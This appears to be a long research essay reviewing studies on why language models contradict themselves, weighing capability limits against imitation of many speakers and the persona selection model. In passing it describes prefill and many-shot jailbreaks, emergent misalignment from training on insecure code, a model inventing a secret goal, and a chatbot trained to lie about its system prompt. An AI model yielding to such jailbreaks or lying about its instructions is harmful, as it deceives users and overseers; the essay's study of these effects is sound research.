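A model can have everything it needs to answer a question and still not use it. Marks and colleagues give the example of assistants that judge 9.11 to be larger than 9.9, though they are generally good at advanced mathematics. A model that makes this mistake may also correctly subtract 9.11 from 9.9 and get 0.79, which contradicts its comparison. A person could make a similar mistake, because version 9.11 of a program does come after version 9.9, but someone who was clearly doing arithmetic would rarely confuse the two numbering systems. Marks and colleagues think most errors like this come from the network's limited abilities.

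Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, tested whether models act on their own stated beliefs. One of their cases describes a 27-year-old student who has passed none of nine courses. The model has to estimate the probability that the student will drop out and decide whether to offer academic support. Unnecessary support costs 100, while failing to help a student who then drops out costs 1,000. If the probability of dropping out is p, the expected costs are

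offering support: (1 − p) × 100
holding back: p × 1,000

Support has the lower expected loss whenever the risk, p, is above 100/1,100, or about 9%. A model that estimates the risk at 60% and then withholds support has therefore contradicted itself, whether or not 60% is a good estimate.

The researchers built 200 such cases from 20 datasets, on subjects such as medicine, finance and equipment failure. They varied the costs and described each decision in eight ways. They tested six models from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 families, with 2 billion to 12 billion parameters. Under direct prompting, which asks for only a probability and a decision, every model made decisions that contradicted its stated probability between a quarter and half of the time. Deciding by coin toss would produce a contradiction half the time. The larger models did barely better than the smaller ones.

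Asking for written reasoning reduced the error rate to 5–8% for the 12-billion-parameter Gemma and the two larger Qwen models. The smaller models still made errors in 15–50% of cases, even with written reasoning or a worked example in the prompt.

The model had just stated the probability and the prompt supplied both costs, so missing facts can't explain these contradictions. The model failed to apply the probability to the costs. Written reasoning helps because each intermediate result becomes part of the text from which the model predicts the next step.

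A defender of the mixture account could reply that people often state a risk and then ignore it, and that asking for a calculation makes the model imitate someone more careful. This may be partly right, but the smaller models were asked for the same calculation and still made many errors, so prompting a model to be careful isn't enough if it can't do the calculation reliably.

Yamin and colleagues also fine-tuned the models, using each model's own earlier probabilities as the correct beliefs. The training therefore taught them how to get from a belief to a decision, but nothing new about students or loans. After training on examples with worked calculations, the same three models misapplied the costs in fewer than 2% of cases when the type of description was familiar. Models trained on short answers alone still made errors in 16–43% of cases when the whole class of description was new. Part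 of what they had learned was evidently tied to particular ways of presenting a decision.

The study also found that models contradict themselves across contexts. They changed their probability estimates when the researchers added payoffs to a case without changing the evidence. Under direct prompting, the shift was 0.16 to 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, after allowing for sampling noise. Written reasoning didn't reliably prevent the shift. The mixture account is more plausible here, since a person worried about a large loss might well exaggerate the risk.

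These results count against the simple prediction that greater size eliminates contradictions, at least when models must answer immediately. But 12 billion parameters is small by current standards, and Yamin and colleagues cite earlier evaluations in which frontier models were imperfect but fairly coherent. Within the range they tested, greater size helped mainly when the model could write out its reasoning.

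### A habit of answering "No"

A preference for one form of answer can also produce contradictions. Suppose a model tends to answer "No" to any yes/no question about a sum. It will answer correctly when asked whether 3 + 5 = 9, but when asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, it will contradict its answer of "8" to "What is 3 + 5?"

Claude Haiku 4.5 seems to have such a habit. Before giving its contradictory reply about 3 + 5, it checked the sum in its written reasoning and found it correct, yet still began the reply with "No". Marks and colleagues attribute this to a strong bias towards "No" on yes/no questions about basic arithmetic, and mention that other researchers have documented similar reversals in several assistants. They admit that people on the internet don't often reverse themselves like this about simple facts, so the case seems to count against their view that a chatbot's replies come from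 a simulated character.

Contradictions are even more surprising because models often stay consistent with the start of a reply. For example, if someone inserts "Sure, I'm happy to help you" at the start of the model's answer to a harmful request, the model will often go on to help.

Marks and colleagues reply that the network tries and fails to combine two beliefs about the Assistant: that it says "No" to simple sums, and that it is knowledgeable. They compare the network to an actor who does their best with inconsistent stage directions but might still give an unconvincing performance.

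This reply is hard to refute in its general form. In their comparison with fiction, a character's false statement is evidence against the view only if the words serve some purpose other than portraying the character, such as sending a coded message. But almost any bizarre output could come from an author who couldn't do better, so the view rules out very little unless we can predict where the author will fail.

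Their more specific guess, that the Assistant treats simple sums as trick questions, can be tested. Researchers could tell the model that the question is not a trick, which should weaken the bias if the guess is right. They could also have the same model write the lines of a shopkeeper adding up a bill. If the shopkeeper says "No" just as often, the habit probably isn't specific to the Assistant. If only the Assistant has the habit, the guess could still be wrong, because post-training could have made the Assistant prefer "No" without any suspicion of a trick. To separate these possibilities, researchers could look for an internal representation of trick questions, suppress it and see whether the bias disappears.

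Even if the guess is correct, much of the capability-deficit account is still right. The two beliefs about the Assistant might come from imitation, but the contradiction arises because the network can't combine them. A more capable network could portray an Assistant who suspects a trick, checks the sum and then says "Yes".

### Whether the remaining errors become more consistent

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, looked at how much of a model's error is inconsistent from run to run, and how this changes as models grow. They gave each model the same question at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

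error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much individual answers scatter around that average. A model that always picks the same wrong option has only bias. The researchers define error-incoherence as variance divided by total error, which is the share of the error that comes from inconsistency.

A high share of variance in a model's error doesn't necessarily mean frequent contradictions. Suppose a small model answers a question with four options, picking the correct one 40% of the time and each wrong one 20% of the time. If we score its choices by squared error, one of the versions of the measure that Hägele and colleagues used, bias² is 0.48 and variance is 0.72, so variance makes up 60% of the error. A larger model picks the correct option 80% of the time and divides the rest equally among the wrong ones. Its total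 error is only a third as large, but variance makes up 87% of it. In this version of the measure, variance is also the probability that two runs will disagree, which falls from 72% to about 35%. The larger model therefore contradicts itself about half as often, even though it is more "incoherent" by the researchers' definition.

Hägele and colleagues tested Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They roughly estimated each question's difficulty from the length of the largest model's reasoning. Larger models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. On easy questions, variance also made up a smaller share of their error. On the hardest questions, bias fell faster than variance as models grew, and variance's share of the error stayed flat or rose, although the trend was noisy.

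The share also rose with the length of the reasoning, both in Qwen3 and in three commercial models from 2025. This was partly because harder questions need more reasoning, but even on the same question, runs with longer than usual reasoning had more inconsistent errors, despite similar accuracy. Giving models a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced the share in most cases, so long reasoning may often be a sign that a model is struggling. Averaging several answers from OpenAI's o4-mini also reduced variance, in proportion to the number of answers averaged.

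These findings fit the view that contradictions come from a lack of capability, with models mastering easy questions first and remaining unreliable on hard ones. The findings don't establish this view, because Hägele and colleagues did not investigate what caused the variance. On the multiple-choice tests, they also changed the example questions in the prompt from run to run, and some of the variance could come from the model imitating different speakers. Separating that part would require measuring variance by speaker.

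*From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) is harder to reconcile with the idea that larger models contradict themselves less. It tested whether base models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters, gave logically consistent probabilities to related statements. One test was transitivity, which requires that if A is inside B and B is inside C, then A is inside C. Consistency on this test often fell as models grew, in all three families, and so did consistency on simple implications from a premise to a conclusion. The study links the decline to changes in how larger models spread probability between premises and conclusions. One possible reason is that a larger model learns to give the premises high probability before it does the same for the conclusion. It would then have learned more than a smaller model but be less consistent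 until it learned the conclusion too.

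## The claim that post-training selects one speaker

A base model that imitates thousands of speakers could still become a consistent chatbot if post-training limited it to one of them. Popular accounts often describe chatbots this way. In January 2023, Astral Codex Ten's *janus simulators* argued that punishing a model for simulating bad characters produces a model that "only ever simulates one character". Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear* likewise describes a trained chatbot as a model that has learned to always play a single character, usually a friendly and mild-mannered assistant. If that were literally true, a chatbot would have no other speaker to switch to.

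### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues give a more careful version, called the persona selection model. In their account, pre-training teaches the network a distribution over characters based on real people, fiction, and real and imagined AI systems. This includes many guesses about who the "Assistant" in a chat transcript might be, such as someone helpful, rude or manipulative. Each post-training example pairs an input with a reply, which is evidence about the Assistant, and training shifts weight toward the guesses that predicted that reply. Marks and colleagues recommend predicting the finished chatbot's behavior by asking what the Assistant, as the trained network represents it, would do.

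Some of their evidence comes from slips in which a model talks as if it were human. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies" when explaining why humans crave sugar. Another Claude model, running a vending machine business, told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Developers have no obvious reason to train models to make such claims. Marks and colleagues think the network builds the Assistant partly out of human characters and sometimes keeps too many of their traits. If the same chatbot describes itself as software in its next conversation, it has contradicted itself through imitation, even after post-training.

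Despite its name, the persona selection model describes post-training as producing a new distribution over possible Assistants rather than selecting one speaker. The prompt and random sampling still affect which Assistant appears. Marks and colleagues explicitly deny that the Assistant must be a single, coherent character who stays the same in every context.

They also don't claim that the network always stays in character. When Claude Opus 4.6 was given the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat formatting, it treated them as a line in a programmer's notebook file and continued with the file's metadata. They don't claim that the network portrays the Assistant accurately either, so their view allows for the reply about 3 + 5. Post-training can also teach new skills. No character in the pre-training text knew how to call Anthropic's software tools, so the network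 has to learn both the syntax and the fact that the Assistant knows it.

Marks and colleagues are unsure whether a full understanding of the Assistant would explain everything a chatbot does, and they describe a range of views. The "operating system" view is that the network is a neutral simulator and only the characters have goals. The "shoggoth" view, named after a tentacled monster, is that the network has alien goals of its own and wears the Assistant as a mask. The "router" view falls between these and holds that post-training adds a simple mechanism for choosing which character to play. For example, a network trained to keep users engaged might try out characters until one holds the user's attention, even if none of those characters cares about engagement.

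A router could contradict itself across contexts even if it imitated every speaker accurately and had no gaps in its knowledge. If believers in astrology talk longer with a mystic and sceptics talk longer with a debunker, a network trained to prolong conversations would learn to give each group a different speaker.

One experiment suggests that the Assistant's preferences can affect text that the Assistant isn't supposed to be writing. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was about to flip a coin to decide whether to give it a probability problem or ask for help poisoning a city's water. The model had to supply the result of the flip. It chose the outcome that led to the probability problem 88% of the time and the one that led to the poisoning request 1% of the time. Marks and colleagues don't think that observations like this settle which of the views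 is right.

### Two examples of insecure code

A small calculation shows how training examples could act as evidence. Suppose that the network initially gives a probability of 0.98 to an honest and competent Assistant, 0.01 to a malicious one and 0.01 to a careless one. A developer then trains it on examples in which the Assistant writes insecure code that nobody asked for. By Bayes' rule,

p(character | n examples) ∝ p(character) × p(insecure code | character)ⁿ

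With invented chances of writing such code, the probabilities change as follows:

| Character | Before training | Chance of insecure code | After one example | After two examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and competent | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.04 |
| Malicious | 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| Careless | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.27 |

Two examples make the honest Assistant improbable and raise the chance that the next piece of code is insecure from about 3% to about 69%. A malicious character would probably do harm outside programming too. This is how Marks and colleagues explain emergent misalignment, the broad harmful behaviour that can follow training on a narrow set of bad examples. If the user had asked for insecure code, all three characters might have been equally likely to supply it, and the examples would have left their probabilities unchanged.

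Training can also make a model more likely to speak as different characters in different conversations. The chance that two separate conversations would involve different characters was about 4% before training, about 55% after one training example, and about 45% after two.

Ordinary post-training should have the opposite effect. If the Assistant writes secure code instead, the honest character would have done so with probability 0.98 and the careless one with probability 0.5. Ten such examples raise the odds of honest over careless from 98 to 1 to about 82,000 to 1. The odds against a rival multiply with every example, which is the best argument for expecting training to settle on one speaker.

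However, the prompt is evidence too. If a conversation already contains four pieces of insecure code that the Assistant seems to have written unasked, they favour the careless character by 25⁴, or about 390,000 to 1, which outweighs the ten training examples. Marks and colleagues explain many-shot jailbreaks in a similar way. These prompts show the Assistant agreeing to a long series of harmful requests, until the network predicts that it will agree to the next one as well.

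The calculation simplifies real training. A network has no list of three characters, and traits such as carelessness come in degrees and combinations. Bayes' rule can't give weight to a character who started with none, whereas training can teach the network something new. Training also adjusts the network's weights in small steps, which may not add up to the update Bayes' rule prescribes. Marks and colleagues discuss the view that fine-tuning amounts to this kind of updating, and judge it somewhat too strong for the evidence.

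Whether training changes the whole character or only its behaviour in one setting also depends on which characters the network assigned probability to beforehand, and nobody can determine that from the training examples. Suppose we move 0.01 of probability from the honest character to a fourth, who is honest in general but writes insecure code 90% of the time in such exercises. After two examples, this fourth character is the most probable, at about 47%. The model would then have learned a habit limited to exercises like these and could remain trustworthy elsewhere.

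### What "one speaker" could mean

The phrase "one speaker" could mean that a chatbot has a consistent style, such as always being courteous and often using numbered lists. It could also mean that the chatbot's answers in ordinary conversations fit together as one set of beliefs, or that it has the same beliefs in every context, no matter who asks, in what language or after what conversation. Only the last of these would rule out contradictions across contexts.

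A chatbot can have one tone without having one set of beliefs. It might be equally courteous in Russian and English but say in Russian that Popov invented the radio and in English that Marconi did. Its beliefs can also be fairly stable in ordinary conversations but change in an unusual one, as Gemma's answers about chakras did.

Tone should be the easiest of these to train because nearly every example provides evidence of it. A courteous reply is evidence of a courteous Assistant whether the topic is tax law or gardening. But a reply about tax law gives little evidence of whether the Assistant believes in chakras. People who share a tone also disagree with one another, so a polite, well-spoken Assistant could still hold many different sets of beliefs.

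Beliefs that hold in every context are harder to train, because examples can't distinguish between two characters who would have given the same replies. For example, one Assistant might always deny that chakras exist, while another denies it unless the user is a believer. If no believer appears in the training conversations, both characters fit every reply equally well, so training doesn't change their relative odds. Which one the network produces then depends on pre-training, and the pre-training text includes plenty of people who soften their opinions to suit their company. More examples won't help unless some of them include believers.

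Even if a chatbot always gives the same answer, it may not hold the belief that the developer wanted. Marks and colleagues consider how to train a chatbot to keep its system prompt (the instructions placed before a conversation) confidential. A developer could reward it for saying that it doesn't know what the prompt says, or that it can't reveal the prompt. Both replies keep the secret, but the first is false, so rewarding it may teach the network that the Assistant is a character who lies. A developer who rewards uniform answers could therefore end up with a chatbot that hides its disagreements instead of one that has none.

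### A character with little in it

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2025) argues in *the void* that developers under-specified the Assistant from the start. When they first had base models play a helpful AI assistant, no such assistant existed, so the training text contained no record of how one behaved. Developers supplied a sketch of someone helpful, honest and harmless, and the network filled in the rest. As text about chatbots reached the internet, later networks learned from it what an AI assistant is like. Some traits of today's assistants may therefore have begun as accidents in early models.

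If this is right, there may be no complete speaker for post-training to select. A thin description fits many people, and the network can fill in the missing details differently each time, as in the game of twenty questions. For example, Marks and colleagues wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's private reasoning, an unfinished sentence about not revealing its secret goal, and the model completed it with "making paperclips". That goal is a stock example from stories about AI takeover, and they find it extremely implausible that post-training would have encouraged it. The network seems to have used fiction to fill in a secret goal for the Assistant.

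As a possible remedy, nostalgebraist proposed giving the character a full personality from which both its helpfulness and its refusals would follow. People who knew such a character could predict what it would refuse. With a sparse character, the answer may depend on how the network interprets "Claude" on that run.

Richard Ngo, replying to the essay, pointed out that people are under-specified too. Being "Richard" doesn't tell him what to think of an essay, so he consults what he believes about himself, such as that he is polite and seeks the truth, and works out a response that fits. This is a fair point about how characters form, but a person usually remembers the response and can stick to it, while a chatbot without a memory of earlier conversations has to work it out again each time. Chris Leong replied that there is less of a void than there used to be, since developers put much more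 effort into writing down how their models should behave.

The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger also replied that post-training matters far more than the probabilities the network assigned beforehand. He disputed the essay's suggestion that published discussions of dangerous AI could make future assistants dangerous. In his hypothetical model with one good and one bad persona, more of this discussion might shift their relative weight by a couple of bits, where each bit doubles the odds. Post-training would apply pressure many orders of magnitude greater. In the invented code example, ten secure replies similarly shift the odds between the honest and careless characters by almost ten bits.

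Vivek Hebbar doubted that this arithmetic applies, because he expects training to be "extremely non-Bayesian". Jan Kulveit worried that the pressure might entrench, for example, a persona that feels constantly watched and has become fluent in doublethink. Hubinger's argument also works only where post-training favours one persona over the other. On questions that training never touches, no such pressure overrides the network's prior.

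In 2026, nostalgebraist added that assistant characters seem less coherent as models grow more capable, but called this a subjective impression. Researchers could test it by asking successive models the same questions about their own habits, opinions and limits in many separate conversations. If later models contradicted themselves more, greater capability alone would be a poor reason to expect a model to speak as one consistent character.

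### Models that kept an incoherent identity

If training favoured coherent characters, we might expect a model to reject a contradictory description of itself. *The Artificial Self*, a work on how AI systems conceive of themselves, reported that models strongly disfavoured an identity that contradicted itself. It suggested that a coherent identity is easier for the network to predict. But the models had only one incoherent identity to consider, and the same list included a coherent version of it, which may have made the contradictions easy to spot.

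A follow-up experiment in 2026 removed both features. It tested Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, GPT-4o, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.3, giving each model an identity in the system prompt. In one identity, for example, the model was the current conversation, and in another it was a lasting character. Each identity had an incoherent version, such as one in which the model feels solidarity with its other running copies but also regards them as strangers. The models then rated, on a five-point scale, how much they would like to switch to each identity in a list that included their own. The experiment ran 4,200 trials.

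On average, every coherent identity scored higher than its incoherent version, although the two never appeared in the same list. But models rated an incoherent identity much higher when it was the one in their system prompt. Across 48 pairings of an incoherent identity with a list, the identity in the system prompt received the highest average rating 36 times and the second highest the other 12 times.

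GPT-4o and Grok 4.3 accounted for most of this because they preferred the identity they had been given in every pairing. GPT-4o rarely mentioned any contradictions. Grok often found them in the alternatives, but once described its own incoherent identity as consistent. The more advanced models also ranked their own incoherent identity first sometimes, but much less often. Claude Opus 4.6 usually noticed the contradictions, but occasionally defended them as reflecting real uncertainty or dismissed them as planted to test it.

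The high ratings could reflect obedience to the system prompt or a dislike of change, rather than a liking for the identity itself. The analysis also had no error bars. And a model that tolerates contradictions about its own nature might still give consistent answers about chemistry. The experiment does show that a few paragraphs in a system prompt can override a general preference for coherent identities. This fits better with a distribution over Assistants that the prompt can shift than with one fixed character.

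### Training that leaves characters behind

Both the persona selection model and the criticism in *the void* assume that a chatbot's replies come from some kind of character. Strong enough training might produce a system for which that is no longer true. Reinforcement learning, which rewards successful actions, has trained networks from random weights to play chess and Go at a superhuman level, with no human games to copy. These networks pursue a goal without having learned to imitate a character.

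Marks and colleagues still expect post-training to reuse characters, because pre-training has already supplied them and a helpful person could show most of the behaviour that developers reward. They compare this to evolution, which adapted the same forelimb bones for many purposes instead of starting again. The evidence on how much post-training can build from scratch is mixed. They cite one study in which models struggled to learn unfamiliar encryption schemes, and another in which small models seemed to learn to solve hard chess puzzles through fine-tuning alone.

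Post-training is also growing, and Marks and colleagues acknowledge that longer and more intensive training could make AI systems less like characters. They found their account no less useful during 2025, when developers expanded post-training substantially, but they relied on intuition rather than measurement.

Some critics think the change has already begun. They argue that the exact wording of a request used to have a large effect on the quality of the answer, and that reinforcement learning has mostly removed that effect. Defenders reply that a human-like character would also understand a plainly worded request. Greater tolerance of wording is therefore compatible with either one speaker or none.

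The mixture-of-speakers account wouldn't apply to a system that had stopped imitating characters, but such a system could still contradict itself. Rewards for correct answers would push it to answer consistently on problems its trainers could check, such as arithmetic and coding. There would be no comparable pressure on questions they couldn't check, and its contradictions might not resemble any disagreement between people.

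## How the two explanations can be told apart

If a model contradicts itself because it imitates people, its contradictions should look like disagreements between people. If it contradicts itself because it can't recall or work out the answer, there is no particular reason for this resemblance. The two accounts therefore make different predictions, any of which could fail:

| Question | Mixture-of-speakers account | Capability-deficit account |
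|---|---|---|
| Where do contradictions cluster? | On questions that people dispute, even easy ones | On obscure or difficult questions, disputed or not |
| What changes the answer? | Cues about who is writing, asking or being addressed | Anything that disturbs recall or computation, such as a typo |
| Do the answers match real differences between groups? | Yes, each cue brings out answers common in the group it suggests | Only by chance |
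| What happens once the prompt fixes the speaker? | Contradictions mostly disappear | Contradictions remain |

Most of these tests have a confounder. People often argue about subjects on which good evidence is scarce, so a model may also have less information about disputed questions. A prompt that describes a speaker in detail may determine which speaker the model imitates, but it may also help the model retrieve facts. A short description may not determine the speaker at all.

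The match with real groups is the result least likely to occur by chance. Suppose surveys show which of two groups is more likely to say yes to each of 20 questions, and a model's answers shift in the right direction on all 20 when the cue changes. If failures of recall pushed each answer up or down at random, this would happen about once in a million tries. The shifts might still be too large if the model exaggerates the groups' differences, but that would be poor imitation, not a failure of recall.

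### Splitting the variance

A standard result in statistics, the law of total variance, separates contradictions that follow a cue from those that would happen anyway. Let Y be 1 when the model answers "yes" and 0 when it answers "no". Then

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | cue)] + Var(E[Y | cue])

The first term measures how much the answer varies between runs with the same cue, averaged over cues. The second measures how much the average answer varies between cues.

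A model might answer yes with probability 0.9 in one context and 0.1 in another. If the two contexts are equally common, it answers yes half the time overall, so the total variance of its answers is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The variance within each context is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The remaining 0.16, or 64% of the total, is between the contexts. A second model that answers yes with probability 0.5 in both contexts has the same total variance, but all of it is within contexts.

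Two runs of the first model disagree 18% of the time in the same context and 82% of the time in different contexts. Two runs of the second model disagree 50% of the time in either case. If we ignore context, the models look equally inconsistent, because two random runs of either one disagree half the time.

*Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) reports that strong models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same yes/no answer to nearly every rephrasing of a question, while weaker ones such as Llama 3.1 split more evenly between the two answers. It gives only the overall ratio for each question, so the weaker models could have been answering at random every time, or they could have consistently answered "yes" to some phrasings and "no" to others.

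The split also depends on what the researcher measures. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) found that the choice of prompt explained 36% of the variance in how original the output was, while repeated sampling explained 11%. For the quantity of output, prompts explained 4% of the variance and sampling explained 34%.

### Why a large share between contexts is not enough

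A failure of recall can depend on context too. GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother when asked about him, but could not name her son when asked about her. Neither question suggests a different writer, so recall would vary between contexts without any change of speaker.

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) measured how much such effects matter. They altered the prompts in eight standard tests without changing the correct answers, for example by paraphrasing or by adding typos, extra spaces or stray quotation marks. They then split the variance in whether the model was right into a part due to differences in difficulty between questions and a part due to differences between versions of the same question. The second part made up roughly half of the variance in most of the open models, and over a quarter in GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

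These figures are upper limits on the effect of the alterations, because Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt only once and couldn't separate the prompt's effect from random sampling. Some of the alterations might also act as cues about the speaker. Typos suggest a careless writer, and a few of the prompts added a persona or an emotional phrase. A row of blank lines is harder to interpret as a cue, yet the most damaging form of such padding lowered the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1's scores on the multiple-choice tests by an average of 22 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.5 lost only about two points from padding but 6.5 from typos and similar changes to words, not much less than the open models.

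One way to deal with this is to vary the speaker and the wording separately. Researchers could write several descriptions of each speaker and several neutral versions of each question, then split the variance into three parts:

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | speaker, wording)] + E[Var(E[Y | speaker, wording] | speaker)] + Var(E[Y | speaker])

The variance in answers comes from random sampling, from wording with the speaker held fixed, and from the speaker. Suppose that half the wordings give a 0.9 chance of "yes" and the other half 0.1, whoever the speaker is. The 64% figure from the earlier example then stays the same, but all of that variance comes from wording and none from the speaker.

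Even if the speaker accounts for a large share of the contradictions, that wouldn't prove imitation, because a long description of a mystic might cause contradictions just by adding text to the prompt. Replacing it with an equally long description of something irrelevant, such as the mystic's kitchen, would test this.

Splitting the variance also can't distinguish a model that imitates an ignorant speaker from one that lacks the knowledge itself, because both give the same sort of answers. If a prompt reads like a schoolchild's homework, a model may name Sydney as the capital of Australia because the child would probably write that, or because the model lacks the knowledge that it is Canberra. One check is to ask the same question with an expert as the speaker. If the model still can't give the right answer, it probably lacks the knowledge. If it can, the expert prompt may have changed the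 speaker or helped recall in some other way. The mistakes are also evidence, since a good imitator of schoolchildren should say "Sydney" about as often as they do and rarely say "Oslo".

### Four ways of asking whether a statement is true

*Assessing Language Models' Worldview for Fiction Generation* (Khatun and Brown, 2024) was an early test of which kinds of statements models contradict themselves about. Khatun and Brown wanted to know whether models had a stable enough picture of the world to write fiction that departs from it. They gave nine models 885 statements in six categories: facts, conspiracies, controversies, misconceptions, stereotypes and fiction. They used four prompts to ask whether each statement was true. One was a plain question, another added "in the real world", a third appealed to a preference for well-reasoned arguments, and in the fourth the user claimed to believe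 the statement.

All nine models contradicted themselves most often on controversies and misconceptions, as the mixture account predicts. But some also contradicted themselves on plain facts. Mistral-7B, a small open model, agreed that Canadian butter had changed in consistency in 2021, then denied it when the user claimed to believe it, a reversal that a tendency to agree with users can't explain.

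A fifth prompt, in which the user claimed to believe that the statement was false, produced several kinds of contradiction. GPT-3's answers agreed both with a user who thought affirmative action in schools was necessary and with one who thought it wasn't, which looks like a response to a cue about the person asking. When a user doubted that computer companies deliberately release faulty programs, Mistral-7B answered "Yes, you are correct" but then described the practice as common. This seems to be a failure to process the question correctly.

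The evidence is suggestive at best. Khatun and Brown judged the answers by reading them and gave no rates, so we can't tell how much more often the models contradicted themselves on misconceptions than on facts. They also didn't match the categories for difficulty, and only two of their four wordings reveal something about the user.

*Where Knowledge Collides* (Pham, Borkakoty and Hou, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment that measured uncertainty more precisely than earlier work and found that models were less certain about facts that people dispute than about settled ones. That fits the mixture account, but a model could also be uncertain because its training data contains less about the disputed facts.

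### Whether truthfulness belongs to the speaker

In *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) tested a more specific version of the mixture account. They proposed that truthful sources, such as the BBC and the *New York Times*, resemble one another enough for a model to group them into one "persona". The model would infer from a question whether a truthful or an untruthful persona was likely to answer it, and then answer as that persona would.

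If so, it should be possible to predict whether an answer will be true before the model writes it. Joshi and colleagues gave TruthfulQA questions to Alpaca, an early chatbot, and trained a linear probe on its activations at the end of each question. The probe predicted whether the answer would be true with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) of about 0.65, which is better than chance but far from reliable. The probe also beat chance within five of the six largest categories of question, so it wasn't relying only on Alpaca being better at some topics.

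The same signal could also come from an internal estimate of whether the model has learned the answer. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, trained similar probes on ordinary trivia, using models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. The probes predicted correct answers there too, and carried over to questions about cities, birth years and Olympic medals, though not to school maths. When a model replied "I don't know", its probe score was usually low. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) also reports that activations recorded before the answer predict success, and its probes worked less well when the model reasoned at length first. An internal estimate of this kind accounts for these results without any imitation of speakers. A useful next step would be to train a probe on trivia and test it on myths where the model can be shown to have learned both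 the myth and the truth.

In their second experiment, Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned Alpaca on true answers to some of the TruthfulQA questions and tested it on the others. An automatic judge rated 39% of its answers as truthful before this training and 74% after it. Training on false answers reduced the figure to 10%. A model can't learn about the climate from the fact that blood type doesn't affect personality, so the training can't have supplied most of the new correct answers, and Alpaca must have been able to produce them already. The same amount of training on ordinary trivia or search questions brought no improvement, so practice at answering questions doesn't explain the gain.

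Joshi and colleagues mention a simpler explanation in a footnote. Many TruthfulQA questions rest on a false assumption, and "no" is often the right answer, so Alpaca may partly have learned to say "no" more. On a separate set of 83 questions about misconceptions, truthful training raised the score only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error, while false training clearly lowered it, to 31%. On new material, an untruthful speaker was apparently easier to bring out than a truthful one.

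### Arithmetic with named speakers

To control who said what, Joshi and colleagues also built a corpus of equations, each beginning with the name of an agent. Every operator had a true and a false meaning. For example, an operator's true meaning might be addition and its false meaning subtraction, so applying it to 3 and 2 would give 5 under the first and 1 under the second. Truthful agents used the true meaning at least 80% of the time, and untruthful agents used it at most 20% of the time. The researchers trained small networks from scratch on these equations.

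Some agents appeared in training with only three of the four operators. When asked to complete their equations with the fourth, the network gave true answers for the agent who had been truthful on the other three and false answers for the agent who had been untruthful. It had inferred how each agent would use an operator it had never seen that agent use. In a second corpus, the three agents who appeared with all four operators were each truthful about only two of them, so there was no truthful group for the network to recognise. Trained on this corpus, the network often gave false answers even for the most truthful agent, apparently because it copied the most similar agent in its training data.

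A further test gives more direct evidence about contradictions. Just before the network answered, probes could recover both the true and the false result, mostly with over 90% accuracy, whichever kind of agent was speaking. Answers to an unrelated operation were much harder to recover. So in this small world, the network could contradict itself from one speaker to the next even though it had both answers available and didn't lack the knowledge or the ability to calculate.

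Real text rarely labels its speakers so clearly. A myth may also be easier or harder to learn than the truth, whereas in this experiment the two were equally hard by design. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) addressed the first difference in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*. They trained a one-layer network on text in which true statements tended to appear alongside other true statements, and false alongside false. The network first memorised individual facts. It learned to separate true from false only after much longer training, and doing so helped it predict what came next. A network can therefore learn to track reliability from which statements appear together. The order of learning also suggests that a model needs to learn many facts before it can tell reliable speakers from unreliable ones.

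### Learning which source to trust

The discussion so far has assumed that the network represents different speakers separately. It might instead weigh their views against each other and produce a single answer, in which case training on people who disagree needn't lead to contradictions.

In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) looked for this in a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. They replaced the names of famous people with random strings and fine-tuned the model on statements about whom each string meant, such as Cleopatra. Each statement began with one of two tags, which were also random strings. Statements with one tag always agreed with the questions and answers elsewhere in the data, and statements with the other never did. The researchers then trained the model on new statements, some with one tag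 and some with the other, but without questions to show which were right. Afterwards, the model answered questions about the new strings better when their definitions had come with the reliable tag.

The effect was small, though it grew with the size of the model and first became noticeable at about a billion parameters. It also depended on word order and disappeared, for instance, when the famous name came before the string. In one test, the model learned more from definitions with a tag it had never seen than from definitions with the reliable tag, a result Krasheninnikov and colleagues couldn't explain.

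Another experiment tested whether the model retained where a definition came from. With the usual word order, a linear probe couldn't identify which tag had accompanied a string, but it could when the string came before the tag, so models sometimes do retain the source. If a model has learned a claim without its source, a cue about the source can do little to bring out that claim, and the disagreement between sources may never appear as a contradiction in the model's answers.

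More recent studies test whether models weigh sources inside a prompt. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) gave 13 models conflicting claims attributed to sources such as governments and newspapers, and found that the models followed a highly consistent ranking of which to believe. However, *The SMeL Test* (2025), a test of media literacy, found that models had difficulty using the reliability of sources properly.

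### The decisive experiment

The best test would control all of a model's training data. Researchers could invent a world of several thousand facts and write three corpora about it. The first would have a single author. The second would have two authors with different styles, who agree on half the facts and disagree on the rest. The third would contain the same claims as the second, but with the styles shuffled so that style gave no clue to who believed what. The researchers would then train models of several sizes on each corpus, ask every question many times in each style and in several neutral wordings, and count the contradictions.

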